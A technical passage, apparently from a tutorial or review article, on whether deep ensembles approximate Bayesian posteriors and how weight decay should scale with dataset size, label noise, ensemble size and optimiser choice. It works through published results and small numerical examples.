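Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, work out the limit as M grows. They idealise training as a smooth path downhill. Every starting point then leads to some local minimum, and the starting points that lead to the same minimum form its *basin of attraction*. A member ends at minimum m_i exactly as often as the random starting weights fall into that minimum's basin:

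q_∞(w) = Σ_i P(start in basin i) · δ(w − m_i)

Adding members makes the ensemble a better estimate of q_∞, which depends on the training procedure. In the two-peak example, the ensemble approaches 0.60 if half of the starting weights lie in each basin. If the initialisation is changed so that 80% of them lead to the narrow peak, it approaches 0.78. The correct answer is 0.45 in both cases, because the prior, the data and therefore the posterior are the same.

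The theorem assumes separate, countable minima, whereas the minima of real networks form continuous families. Wild and colleagues say that the ensemble still depends on the starting distribution in that case. In their El Niño work, McAfee and Barnes likewise call ensembles "not Bayesian in the classical sense" because ensembles do not converge to the posterior.

Wilson and Izmailov accept that deep ensembles do not converge to the exact posterior, and point out that the Laplace approximation and ordinary variational inference do not either. When those methods use a Gaussian that fits the posterior badly, drawing more samples only describes that Gaussian more precisely.

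### The term that ordinary training leaves out

A calculation shows what separates an ensemble from the posterior. The KL divergence from any distribution q over weights to the posterior is, up to a constant,

KL(q ‖ posterior) = (average training loss under q, with weight decay) − (entropy of q)

The posterior is the q that minimises the whole expression. The loss term concentrates probability near the minima, and the entropy term spreads it out. In the linear example, let q be a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and variance v. The variance adds 2.5v to the average loss, and the entropy is ½ ln v plus a constant. The expression 2.5v − ½ ln v is smallest at v = 0.2, which is the correct posterior variance. Without the entropy term, the minimum would be at v = 0.

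Wild and colleagues prove that an ensemble corresponds to the second case, because gradient descent over distributions on the average loss alone amounts to independent training runs from random starting points. They conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word". To restore the entropy term, they add random noise to each training step, scaled to the strength of that term. With enough training time, the members of this *deep Langevin ensemble* are draws from the posterior.

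D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, get the same effect by making the members push one another apart. Their update for member i, with step size ε, is

w_i ← w_i + ε [ ∇ log p(w_i | D) − Σ_j ∇k(w_i, w_j) / Σ_j k(w_i, w_j) ]

The first term in the brackets corresponds to ordinary training with weight decay. The function k measures the similarity of two members and falls towards zero as they move apart, so the second term pushes each member away from its neighbours. The second term also estimates how crowded the members are at w_i, which the entropy term needs. As the number of members goes to infinity, this estimate becomes exact and the ensemble converges to the posterior.

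Members can have very different weights and still compute the same function, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried a version in which k compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. On a toy regression problem with a gap between two clusters of data, this version came close to HMC. Plain ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights were too confident in the gap.

The results on real images were mixed. The table compares plain ensembles with one variant of each kind of repulsion. The last column is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has higher predictive entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one. The unfamiliar images were MNIST digits for FashionMNIST clothing and SVHN house numbers for CIFAR-10.

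| Training data | Ensemble | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Plain | 91.1% | 0.129 | 0.958 |
| FashionMNIST | Repulsion between weights | 91.2% | 0.128 | 0.960 |
| FashionMNIST | Repulsion between outputs | 91.3% | 0.125 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 85.6% | 0.277 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between weights | 85.9% | 0.276 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-10 | Repulsion between outputs | 84.9% | 0.282 | 0.791 |

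Repulsion between outputs, which matched HMC best on the toy problem, was clearly worse than the plain ensemble on CIFAR-10.

Wild and colleagues compared plain, Langevin and repulsive Langevin ensembles on eight regression datasets and found that none was consistently best. The repulsive version had a lower NLL than the plain ensemble on the wine data (7.1 against 14.7) but a higher one on the protein data (48.8 against 11.2).

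They attribute this to M being tiny compared with the number of minima. They demonstrate it with a wavy one-dimensional loss that has 2,000 identical valleys and an ensemble of 20. Sixteen members each ended up alone in a valley, and all three methods left them in almost the same places. A member with no neighbour has nothing to repel it, and the noise only moves it around the bottom of its valley. The convergence theorems are correct, but they describe ensembles far larger than anyone trains.

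### Infinitely wide networks

There is one setting where theorists can compare the ensemble's spread with a posterior exactly. As the hidden layers of a network grow without limit, and with a suitable scaling of the weights, training with squared error makes the network behave as if it were linear in its weights. Unlike the one-weight example, this model has far more weights than data and no weight decay, so part of each random starting function survives training and the members still differ. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from the formula for the trained network:

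f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the network's function before training, and X and Y are the training inputs and labels. The *neural tangent kernel* Θ measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. Training therefore corrects f₀'s errors on the data, and Θ determines how much each correction changes the output at other inputs.

The starting functions are draws from a *Gaussian process* with covariance K, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The trained functions would be draws from a Bayesian posterior if K were proportional to Θ. But K equals only the last layer's contribution to Θ, and the earlier layers also contribute. Given how the networks learn, the starting functions vary too little for a plain ensemble to be interpreted as a posterior in this limit.

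He and colleagues add the missing variation by hand. For each member they draw a second set of starting weights, set its last layer to zero and call the result w*. They then compute a fixed random function

δ(x) = ∇_w f(x, w₀) · w*

and add it to the network's output during both training and prediction, without ever training it. This is a form of prior function. With δ included, the starting functions have covariance Θ, and each trained member is an exact draw from the posterior of a Gaussian process with that kernel.

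They also prove that the modified ensemble is always at least as uncertain as the plain one. In an example with one training point and one test point, K has variance 1 at both points and covariance 0.5 between them, and Θ has variance 2 at both and covariance 1.2. After training, the variance at the test point is 0.76 for the plain ensemble and 1.28 for the modified one. Training only the last layer, which gives an exact posterior for the kernel K, would result in a variance of 0.75.

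Extra caution helps mainly on unfamiliar data. He and colleagues trained ensembles on the first 700,000 records of a chronological dataset of flight delays and tested them on progressively later flights. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than the others on flights soon after the training data, but better as the gap grew. After training on MNIST digits, an ensemble of ten modified networks had an error rate about 0.2 percentage points higher on ordinary test digits. But on a mixture of digits and unfamiliar letters from NotMNIST, its error rate among predictions made with at least 60% confidence was over 15% lower than that of the other ensembles. He and colleagues found no clear difference of this kind with CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

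The proof covers only networks whose kernel stays fixed during training, so their hidden layers hardly learn new features. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The wide-network result is good evidence that a plain ensemble's spread is not necessarily the right size, but weaker evidence about how large the error is in an ordinary ResNet.

### Exactly Bayesian, with a prior taken from the data

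*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) argues that the ensemble is an exact posterior rather than an approximation. The argument uses *empirical Bayes*, in which the prior is chosen using the data. Here, the chosen prior is the one with the highest evidence p(D), which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. If any prior is allowed, the evidence is highest when the prior puts all its probability on weights with the maximum likelihood. Bayes' rule leaves such a prior unchanged because all of these weights have the same likelihood. An equal mixture of M maximum-likelihood networks is one such prior, so it is also its own posterior, and averaging the members' predictions computes the predictive integral exactly.

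The proof requires every member to reach the maximum likelihood, which rules out weight decay. It also requires this maximum to exist. With cross-entropy loss and data that the network can fit perfectly, there is no maximum unless the weights are bounded, because scaling up the logits always raises the likelihood.

The earlier example with one dog shows a more serious difficulty. There, w = 3 gave the observed label the highest probability, so the prior with the highest evidence puts all its probability on w = 3. The posterior is then the same as the prior, and the prediction for the second animal is 0.998, the overconfident answer that averaging was supposed to correct. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that one could call such priors too strong, since they make the inference trivial. They also note that infinitely many priors tie for the highest evidence, and that the theorem doesn't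 determine which of them gives the best uncertainty estimates.

Their result is compatible with that of Wild and colleagues, who fix the prior before seeing the data. The disagreement is over whether a distribution chosen after seeing the data, with no restriction on its form, should count as a prior. If it should, ensembles are Bayesian, but the theorem then does not guarantee that their uncertainty estimates are good.

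### Comparison with long Monte Carlo runs

None of this theory predicts how close an ensemble of ordinary size comes to the posterior of an ordinary network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) measured this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using the very long HMC runs mentioned earlier. For CIFAR-10 they used a 20-layer ResNet and 40,960 training images, without data augmentation. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 passes through the data, for a total of about 61 million across the three chains. They ran similar experiments on CIFAR-100 and IMDB film reviews, and compared the results on the image data with ensembles of 50 networks.

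The HMC average had higher accuracy and a better log-likelihood than the ensemble on all three datasets, and calibration was comparable. HMC was also better at recognising unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853 for SVHN and 0.857 against 0.853 for CIFAR-100. The ensemble's predictions were distinctly different from HMC's. They were about as close to HMC's as those of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that needs little computation, and closer than those of variational inference with an independent Gaussian per weight. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's claim in its relative form, that an ensemble approximates the posterior better than some methods that are called Bayesian, but the approximation is not close. Later researchers doubt that even these HMC chains explored the whole posterior, so the ensemble's true distance from it is uncertain.

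The order reversed on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photos altered in 16 ways, such as by added noise, at five strengths. HMC was the least accurate method, and at high strengths even a single ordinary network beat it. Ensembles were consistently more robust. An ensemble that matched the posterior perfectly would have done worse on these images. Wilson and Izmailov accept this, and cite further work in which exact Bayesian averaging generalises worse than an ensemble when training and test data differ.

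The runs also complicate the picture of a posterior made of isolated peaks. Izmailov and colleagues used a standard convergence test to check whether separate chains gave the same range of predictions as a single one. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB passed, even though some individual weights failed badly. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, yet its predictions varied almost as much as those of several chains. At least some of the posterior's varied solutions must therefore lie in connected regions, which fits the low-loss paths that Garipov, Draxler and their colleagues found between trained networks in 2018. An ensemble picks scattered points from these regions and leaves out the solutions between them.

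### Giving each member a width

If the missing width matters, one can replace each spike with a narrow distribution. Hoffmann and Elster use a Gaussian centred on each MAP estimate. They leave training unchanged, treat only the last layer's weights as random, and calculate each Gaussian's variance afterwards with a formula. This adds a term to the epistemic uncertainty that shrinks to zero as the data grow. They expect the term to matter most when the goal is to find the underlying regression function. When the goal is to predict the next noisy observation, label noise may make the difference negligible.

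Jordahn and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained 30 networks for each of five tasks: CIFAR-10 with two sizes of ResNet, CIFAR-100, the sentiment of film-review sentences, and the energy of molecules. Around every trained network they fitted three kinds of local distribution:

- *SWAG* continues training at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights visited along the way.
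- The *last-layer Laplace approximation* fits its Gaussian to the last layer only.
- The third method reshapes that Laplace approximation with a *normalising flow*, a series of learned transformations that lets it depart from a Gaussian.

They also included SWA, which uses the average of the weights that SWAG visits and leaves out the width. For each ensemble size, they drew 30 random combinations of networks and ranked the five methods by test log-likelihood. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best.

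| Method | 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimates only (plain ensemble) | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA (averaged weights, no width) | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with normalising flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

With a single network, SWAG performed best and the MAP estimate performed worst. By ten members the plain ensemble was in front, and at twenty it beat almost every ensemble with local structure on every task. Some ensembles with local structure kept a marginal lead only on the molecules. SWA alone often did better than SWAG there, so the gain did not come from modelling the spread around each solution. Accuracy was similar for all methods once there was more than one network.

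Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The predictions had stopped improving by 200 samples, so the richer ensembles were not limited by too few samples. Fitting unequal mixing weights made no difference. For SWAG and the Laplace approximation on the two CIFAR datasets, they also multiplied the covariance of every local distribution by a factor between 0.001 and 1. In all cases but one, narrower distributions gave a better log-likelihood than the originals. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat both extremes with five or ten members, but the advantage faded as the ensemble grew.

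On unfamiliar data, the ensembles with local structure remained better at ten and twenty members, though Jordahn and colleagues call the margin very small. But these ensembles predicted less well on ordinary test data, and the best local method varied with the dataset and the architecture.

Jordahn and colleagues suggest several reasons. The local distributions are crude, since two are Gaussian and two cover only the last layer. The prior over weights may be a poor one. The tuning may also contribute, because they adjusted each local distribution to make its network well calibrated on its own, and averaging well-calibrated networks produces an underconfident ensemble. HMC with a plain Gaussian prior beat a 50-network ensemble on ordinary test data, which favours the first and third explanations over a general failure of Bayesian averaging.

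The choice of method depends on how many networks fit in memory. With one or two, it is worth adding a local distribution around each network's weights, and a last-layer distribution needs little extra memory. With ten or more, Jordahn and colleagues recommend the plain ensemble. In their experiments, SWAG stored 25 to 100 additional copies of the weights for each member, and the same memory would hold a far larger plain ensemble.

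## How should weight decay change with dataset size, label noise and ensemble size?

Practitioners often copy a weight decay setting from earlier work, but the same value corresponds to a different prior when the training set size changes. A sensible prior also depends on how noisy the labels are.

### A fixed prior needs a penalty that shrinks as 1/N

Under a Gaussian prior with variance σ², a MAP estimate minimises the summed cross-entropy plus ‖w‖²/(2σ²). Training software usually minimises the mean loss instead, so that the size of a gradient step does not depend on the number of examples. Dividing the whole expression by N gives

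(1/N) Σ_i −log p(y_i | x_i, w) + ‖w‖² / (2σ²N)

Dividing the negative log posterior by the dataset size N doesn't move its minimum, but it does divide the penalty's coefficient by N. Keeping the same prior while adding data therefore means shrinking the coefficient in proportion to 1/N.

The weight decay coefficient follows one of two conventions. Many optimisers subtract α times the weight, scaled by the learning rate, at each step. This corresponds to a penalty of ½α‖w‖², so α = 1/(σ²N). Other code adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss without the ½, and the coefficient for the same prior is then 1/(2σ²N). Confusing the two changes the prior variance by a factor of two.

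Under the first convention, α = 0.0005, a common setting for image classifiers, implies a prior variance of 1/(0.0005 × 50,000) = 0.04 when N = 50,000. When N = 1,000, the same α implies a variance of 2, which is fifty times larger. To keep the variance at 0.04 with 1,000 examples, α would have to be 0.025.

In the one-weight linear model, the prior and noise both have variance 1, and the four observations at x = 1 average 1.0. In mean-loss form, the penalty is w²/8 and the estimate is 0.8. With 100 observations that also average 1.0, the penalty should be w²/200, which gives an estimate of 0.99. If the modeller leaves the penalty at w²/8, the estimate stays at 0.8 for any number of observations with that average.

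N is the size of the full training set, even though each training step uses a small batch. This assumes that the code averages the loss over the batch. If it sums the loss over a batch of B examples instead, the weight decay coefficient has to be B times larger.

Dwaracherla and colleagues used the 1/N rule when they trained image classifiers on 10, 100, 1,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 photos. Their weight decay was 30/N, which gives 3, 0.3, 0.03 and 0.0006. The last value is close to the customary 0.0005. They chose the constant 30 by trying several values on an ensemble of ten networks and used it at all four sizes, so the experiment doesn't test the rule against a fixed coefficient.

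The rule doesn't determine the constant, which varies with the architecture and the kind of data. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) used a weight decay of 0.0001 for ResNets on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. Multiplying the two gives a constant of 128, about four times the one for CIFAR-10.

### A benchmark with a known prior

Nobody knows the true prior for a set of photos, so nobody can check whether a weight decay setting matches it. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, got around this by generating the data from random networks:

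1. Draw a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Its weights follow Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme in which wider layers get smaller weights.
2. Draw N inputs, each consisting of two numbers from a standard Gaussian.
3. Compute the network's two logits for each input, divide them by β and apply the softmax.
4. Draw each label at random from the resulting probabilities.

The label-noise temperature β is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5, and N ranges from 1 to 1,000. If the two logits differ by 0.1 before they are divided by β, the likelier class has a probability of 0.99995 with β = 0.01 and 0.73 with β = 0.1. With β = 0.5 the probability is 0.55, so the label is nearly random.

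The random networks are the prior in this benchmark, and exact Bayesian inference with that prior would give the best possible predictions on average. The ensemble members have the same architecture as the network that produced the labels.

Osband and colleagues tried two rules for the ensemble's L2 penalty:

- λ / (MN)
- λd√β / (MN)

Here d is the number of input dimensions, which is 2 in the original benchmark, and λ is the base strength. They tried seven values of λ, from 0.0001 to 100 in powers of ten, for ensembles of up to 100 members. The table gives the penalty coefficients for d = 2, M = 10, N = 100 and λ = 1.

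| β | λ/(MN) | λd√β/(MN) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (little noise) | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00063 |
| 0.5 (much noise) | 0.001 | 0.0014 |

A modeller with real data doesn't know β. The second rule can be used here because the accompanying code library, Google DeepMind's *The Neural Testbed*, passes each method some prior knowledge about the problem along with the training data.

### Why noisier labels need a stronger penalty

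Regression shows the effect of noise most directly. Suppose the labels have noise variance s² and the prior variance is σ². The negative log posterior is Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))²/(2s²) + ‖w‖²/(2σ²). People usually train on the plain mean squared error, so multiply everything by 2s²/N:

(1/N) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + (s² / (Nσ²)) ‖w‖²

The weight decay coefficient is proportional to the noise variance. With s² = 1, σ² = 1 and N = 100 it is 0.01, and doubling the noise standard deviation raises it to 0.04. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband et al.) proves that this coefficient gives the exact Bayesian posterior for a linear model with Gaussian noise, if training also includes suitable random perturbations.

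In classification, cross-entropy is already a log-likelihood, so no noise variance is missing from it. Label noise affects the prior instead, because less noisy labels come from larger logits, which require larger weights.

Osband and colleagues do not derive √β, but a scaling argument comes close to it. The Testbed network has three layers of weights and uses ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero and leave other inputs unchanged. If every weight is multiplied by c (and the biases are scaled to match), each layer contributes a factor of c, so the logits grow by a factor of c³. To make the logits 1/β times larger, c must be β^(−1/3). The squared weights, and hence the prior variance, then grow by a factor of β^(−2/3), so the matching penalty is proportional to β^(2/3).

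For β = 0.01 each weight must be 4.6 times larger, so its square is 21.5 times larger. Multiplying only the last layer by 100 would also work, but it would make that layer's squared weights 10,000 times larger. An L2 penalty therefore favours spreading the scaling over all three layers.

The exponent 2/3 is close to the 1/2 in the Testbed rule. The difference can be measured because the generator's prior is known. Xavier initialisation gives the weights between the two hidden layers a variance of 2/(50 + 50) = 0.02. The scaling above changes this to 0.02 × β^(−2/3), so the exact penalty coefficient for a single network is 25β^(2/3)/N. The table shows the λ at which each rule reproduces this coefficient.

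| β | Exact coefficient × N | λ needed in λ/N | λ needed in λd√β/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 11.1 |

The right λ varies almost fourteenfold across the three settings without the noise factor but less than twofold with it, so one value can then serve all three reasonably well. The two outer layers have a prior variance of about 0.038 and need roughly half these λ values, which a single penalty for the whole network cannot provide. Matching the prior also doesn't guarantee the best predictions from a handful of MAP estimates, so in practice people choose λ by validation performance.

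In later work from the same group, Dwaracherla and colleagues multiply λ by d/√β instead of d√β on their version of the Testbed, which makes the penalty stronger when the labels are cleaner. For d = 2 and β = 0.01, the factor is 20 instead of 0.2.

The scaling argument and the regression formula both favour √β. So does the Langevin sampler in the original Testbed, which Osband and colleagues give a prior variance of λN/(d√β). This variance grows with the dataset size, which makes little sense for a summed loss. But if the sampler uses the mean loss, the penalty becomes d√β/(2λN), which has the same form as their ensemble rule. Dwaracherla and colleagues also make their prior functions larger when β is smaller, which makes sense if clean labels come from large logits. The inverted factor may be a mistake in the write-up.

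The inversion would be hard to detect from their results because they tuned λ over a hundredfold range. For d = 2 and β = 0.01, the inverted rule covers summed-loss penalties from 2 to 200, while the √β rule would cover 0.02 to 2 with the same values of λ. The exact value for the middle layer is 1.2, slightly below the inverted rule's range.

### The factor for input dimension

The factor d has a weaker justification. A hidden unit in the first layer sums d products of weights and inputs. If the inputs have variance 1, the variance of this sum is d times the variance of the weights, so the weight variance must fall as 1/d to keep the sum the same size. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (2024) describes the same requirement for initial weights, whose standard deviation should fall as one over the square root of the number of inputs to the layer. The penalty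 is inversely proportional to the prior variance, so it grows in proportion to d.

But the argument applies only to the first layer, and the Testbed rule multiplies the penalty on every layer. Even in the first layer, Xavier initialisation sets the variance to 2/(d + 50), so raising d from 2 to 100 should make the penalty about 2.9 times stronger, but the rule makes it 50 times stronger. In the original Testbed d is always 2, so the factor only doubles λ. With this rule, the best λ for data with many input dimensions, such as images, is likely to be much smaller.

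### Should the penalty depend on ensemble size?

Under Bayes' rule, the prior on one network's weights does not depend on how many other networks are trained, yet both Testbed rules divide by the ensemble size M. If each member minimised its own mean loss plus (λ/(MN))‖w‖², its prior variance would be M/(2λ), so adding members would weaken the regularisation of every member. With λ = 1, the variance would be 0.5 for a single network, 5 for each member of an ensemble of ten and 50 for each member of an ensemble of a hundred.

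The division by M makes sense if the code trains the whole ensemble with one loss that averages over the members. Such a loss is

(1/M) Σ_m (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(w_m) + c Σ_m ‖w_m‖²

where ℓ_i(w_m) is the cross-entropy of member m on example i. The data term carries a factor of 1/M and the penalty does not. Setting c = λ/(MN) gives both the same factor, and the loss becomes

(1/M) Σ_m [ (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(w_m) + (λ/N) ‖w_m‖² ]

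The members share no weights, so minimising the total minimises each bracket separately. Each member therefore has the ordinary penalty λ/N, whatever the ensemble size.

Several facts support this second reading. The loss in *Epistemic Neural Networks* penalises all the parameters together and averages the data term over a random index, which in an ensemble selects the member. DeepMind's example code for its library of such networks trains an ensemble of ten by drawing ten indices and averaging their losses. When Dwaracherla and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 members separately, they used 30/N for a single network and for ensembles of 10 and 100, without dividing by M. This doesn't settle how the Testbed's ensemble code combines the terms, but it would be strange for the same group to want a weaker prior for larger ensembles in one experiment and not in the other.

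For members trained in separate runs, as in the 2017 recipe, the penalty should therefore be λ/N. Copying the Testbed formula into an ordinary training script would make the penalty M times too weak. This matters less for Osband and colleagues' own results, because they tried values of λ spanning a factor of a million at every ensemble size, which is more than enough to compensate for a factor of 100.

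### When the dataset keeps growing

The 1/N rule matters most when data arrive during training. Osband and colleagues also tested their methods on *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of a fixed set of actions and sees the reward of that action only. There were up to 1,000 actions and 50,000 time steps, with β = 0.1. After t steps the learner has t training examples, so they set the penalty to

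2λ√β / t

With λ = 1, the coefficient is 0.63 at the first step, 0.0063 after 100 steps and 0.000013 after 50,000, while the implied prior variance stays at 0.79. Keeping the first coefficient for the whole run would hold the weights near zero long after there was enough data to justify larger values. Using the last coefficient from the start would imply a prior variance of almost 40,000 at the first step, which is too wide to constrain the weights much.

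The factor of 2 appears to be left over from the two-dimensional benchmark. Osband and colleagues kept it for bandits with 10 and 50 input dimensions, where the original rule would have a factor of 10 or 50. The bandit rule also doesn't contain M, although they used the rule for ensembles.

### Three different temperatures

Three different numbers in this literature are called a temperature, and only the first appears in the Testbed rule.

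| Temperature | What it divides | Effect on the members |
|---|---|---|
| Label-noise temperature, β | The true logits that generate the labels | The members train on noisier or cleaner labels |
| Posterior temperature, T | The log posterior | None, since the peaks stay where they are |
| Calibration temperature | A trained network's logits | The weights stay the same and the stated confidence changes |

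Practitioners fit the calibration temperature after training, usually on held-out data. A value above 1 makes the network less confident, and a value below 1 makes it more confident.

Dividing the log posterior by a temperature T sharpens the posterior when T is below 1 and flattens it when T is above 1. A sampler therefore spends more time near the peaks at low T. But the peaks stay at the same weights, so a method that only maximizes the posterior density finds the same solutions at every T.

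Some authors divide only the log-likelihood by T and leave the prior alone. This does move the peaks. The members now minimise (1/T) Σ_i ℓ_i(w) + ‖w‖²/(2σ²), and multiplying by T/N gives

(1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(w) + (T / (2σ²N)) ‖w‖²

Setting T to 0.1 therefore weakens the weight decay tenfold. In the earlier example with 50,000 images, α would fall from 0.0005 to 0.00005. The same would happen if the prior variance rose from 0.04 to 0.4, or if every example appeared ten times in the training set. The ensemble members depend only on T/(σ²N), so someone who tunes the weight decay cannot tell which of the three has changed.

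The one-weight model with four observations makes the difference between the two kinds of tempering concrete:

| Version of the posterior | Peak | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (T = 1) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Whole posterior tempered, T = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood only tempered, T = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Both versions are about half as wide as the ordinary posterior, but an ensemble would notice only the second.

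### Cold posteriors

The posterior temperature became disputed in 2020, when Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posteriors of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews. At T = 1, the Bayes posterior, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Lowering T well below 1 made them better than the single network's, which Wenzel and colleagues called the *cold posterior* effect. A cold posterior counts every training example 1/T times and narrows the prior variance from σ² to Tσ², which Bayes' rule does not allow if the model and the prior are right.

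The cold posterior effect matters for deep ensembles because an ensemble is close to a posterior at T = 0. Tempering the whole posterior multiplies the entropy term from the previous section by T, so at T = 0 only the training loss is left, as in a plain ensemble. A posterior at T = 0 keeps only its highest peak, though, whereas an ensemble keeps every peak that its training runs reach. Still, if cold posteriors predict better than the correct one, ignoring the posterior's width around each member may do little harm to an ensemble's predictions.

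Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each has a counterpart in the weight decay rule.

Aitchison argued that benchmark datasets contain mostly images on which several labellers agreed. If a network gives the correct label probability p, the chance that three independent labellers all choose it is p³, so the log-likelihood of their agreement is three times that of a single label. Training on the agreed label as if one person had supplied it therefore counts only a third of the evidence. Tempering the likelihood with T = 1/3 corrects this, which for an ensemble means dividing the weight decay by three. As in the Testbed rule, cleaner labels call for a weaker penalty.

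Izmailov and colleagues found little evidence of the cold posterior effect in long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs without data augmentation, and concluded that augmentation was largely responsible for the effect.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the cold posterior effect arises because the standard Gaussian is a poor prior. Fortuin and colleagues later built priors modelled on the weights of trained networks. These reduced the effect in fully connected networks but slightly increased it in ResNets.

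Noci and colleagues tested all three explanations in 2021. Artificial curation, augmentation and a bad prior could each produce the cold posterior effect alone, but a real curated dataset did not show it. They concluded that no single cause is likely to account for every case. So a cold posterior that predicts better is a sign that something in the likelihood, the prior or the count of examples is wrong, but it doesn't identify which. The same is true of a weight decay that works best far from the value the prior implies.

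### What counts as an example

Data augmentation makes N ambiguous. Suppose each of 50,000 photos appears in ten randomly cropped or mirrored versions. Ordinary training averages the loss over the versions, so using N = 50,000 in the penalty 1/(2σ²N) counts the ten versions of a photo as one example. Counting them separately would give N = 500,000 and a penalty ten times weaker.

Ten crops of one cat photo give the network more information than one crop, but much less than photos of ten different cats. The effective dataset size is therefore between the number of original images and the number of augmented images, and the appropriate weight decay coefficient α is between the values those two counts give. Theory doesn't determine where in that range it falls. For a prior variance of 0.04, the range is 0.00005 to 0.0005.

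Random reweighting of the data raises a similar issue. In some of their ensembles, Dwaracherla and colleagues drop each example with probability 0.5 for each member and double the weight of the rest. The total weight is still N on average, so the penalty needs no adjustment. Without the doubling, the data would count half as much, and the same penalty would correspond to a prior with half the variance.

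### Weight decay in current optimisers

The derivation assumes that training minimises the loss plus the penalty. Many networks now train with *AdamW*, which does something else. It is a variant of Adam, an optimiser that divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient by the same number, so weights with large gradients decay less. Loshchilov and Hutter designed AdamW to avoid this by shrinking the weights directly, in a separate step:

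w ← w − η · m/√v − ηαw

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and √v is its typical size. This separate shrinking is called *decoupled* weight decay. The two methods are equivalent with plain gradient descent but not with Adam.

Training with AdamW settles where the gradient step and the decay step cancel, which happens when the gradient plus α√v · w is zero. This is also the condition for a minimum of the loss with an L2 penalty whose strength differs from weight to weight. With α = 0.01 and N = 50,000, a weight with √v = 0.1 has an effective L2 coefficient of 0.001 and an implied prior variance of 0.02. For a weight with √v = 0.001, the coefficient is 0.00001 and the variance is 2. The implied prior thus depends on the gradients, which depend on the data, the batch size and the stage of training. An AdamW ensemble therefore has no fixed Gaussian prior, and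 its members are MAP estimates only in a loose sense.

The 1/N rule can still be recovered for AdamW by requiring old updates to fade over the same number of passes through the data, whatever the dataset size. Each AdamW step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηα, so an update shrinks to about 37% of its original size after 1/(ηα) steps. For η = 0.001 and α = 0.01, that is 100,000 steps. With batches of 100, this is 200 passes through a dataset of 50,000 examples, but 2,000 passes through one of 5,000. Keeping it at 200 passes for the smaller dataset requires an α ten times larger, so α is again proportional to 1/N.

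The right AdamW weight decay coefficient α also depends on the learning rate η. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* reports an earlier result by Yang and colleagues that the learning rate should fall in inverse proportion to a layer's width. If η falls, α has to rise by the same factor to keep the memory equally long, so wider networks need a larger α, which the MAP derivation does not predict.

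Batch normalisation further weakens the connection between weight decay and a prior. It rescales the output of each unit to a standard size, so multiplying the weights that lead into the unit by a constant leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Weight decay on those weights therefore does not directly favour some functions over others. It changes how far each gradient step turns the weights, because the same step turns small weights more than large ones. The CIFAR-10 networks of Dwaracherla and colleagues have batch normalisation in all eleven of their convolutional blocks, so their 30/N is better understood as a well-tuned training setting than as a choice of variance for a Gaussian prior.

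## Should weight decay be tuned for one network or for the whole ensemble?

The scaling rules for weight decay leave a constant to set by validation. Practitioners nearly always choose the value that gives a single network the lowest validation loss, then train every ensemble member with it. This takes little compute, but the same value may not give the best ensemble.

### The ambiguity decomposition

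Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, defined the *ambiguity* of an ensemble as the variation of its members' outputs around their average. For squared error, as for the Brier score, the ambiguity is exactly the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss. If the label is y, the members predict f_m and their average is f̄, then

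(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ_m (f_m − y)² − (1/M) Σ_m (f_m − f̄)²

This follows from writing each member's error as (f_m − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' deviations from their average sum to zero.

Suppose the true value is 10 and two members train with either strong or weak decay:

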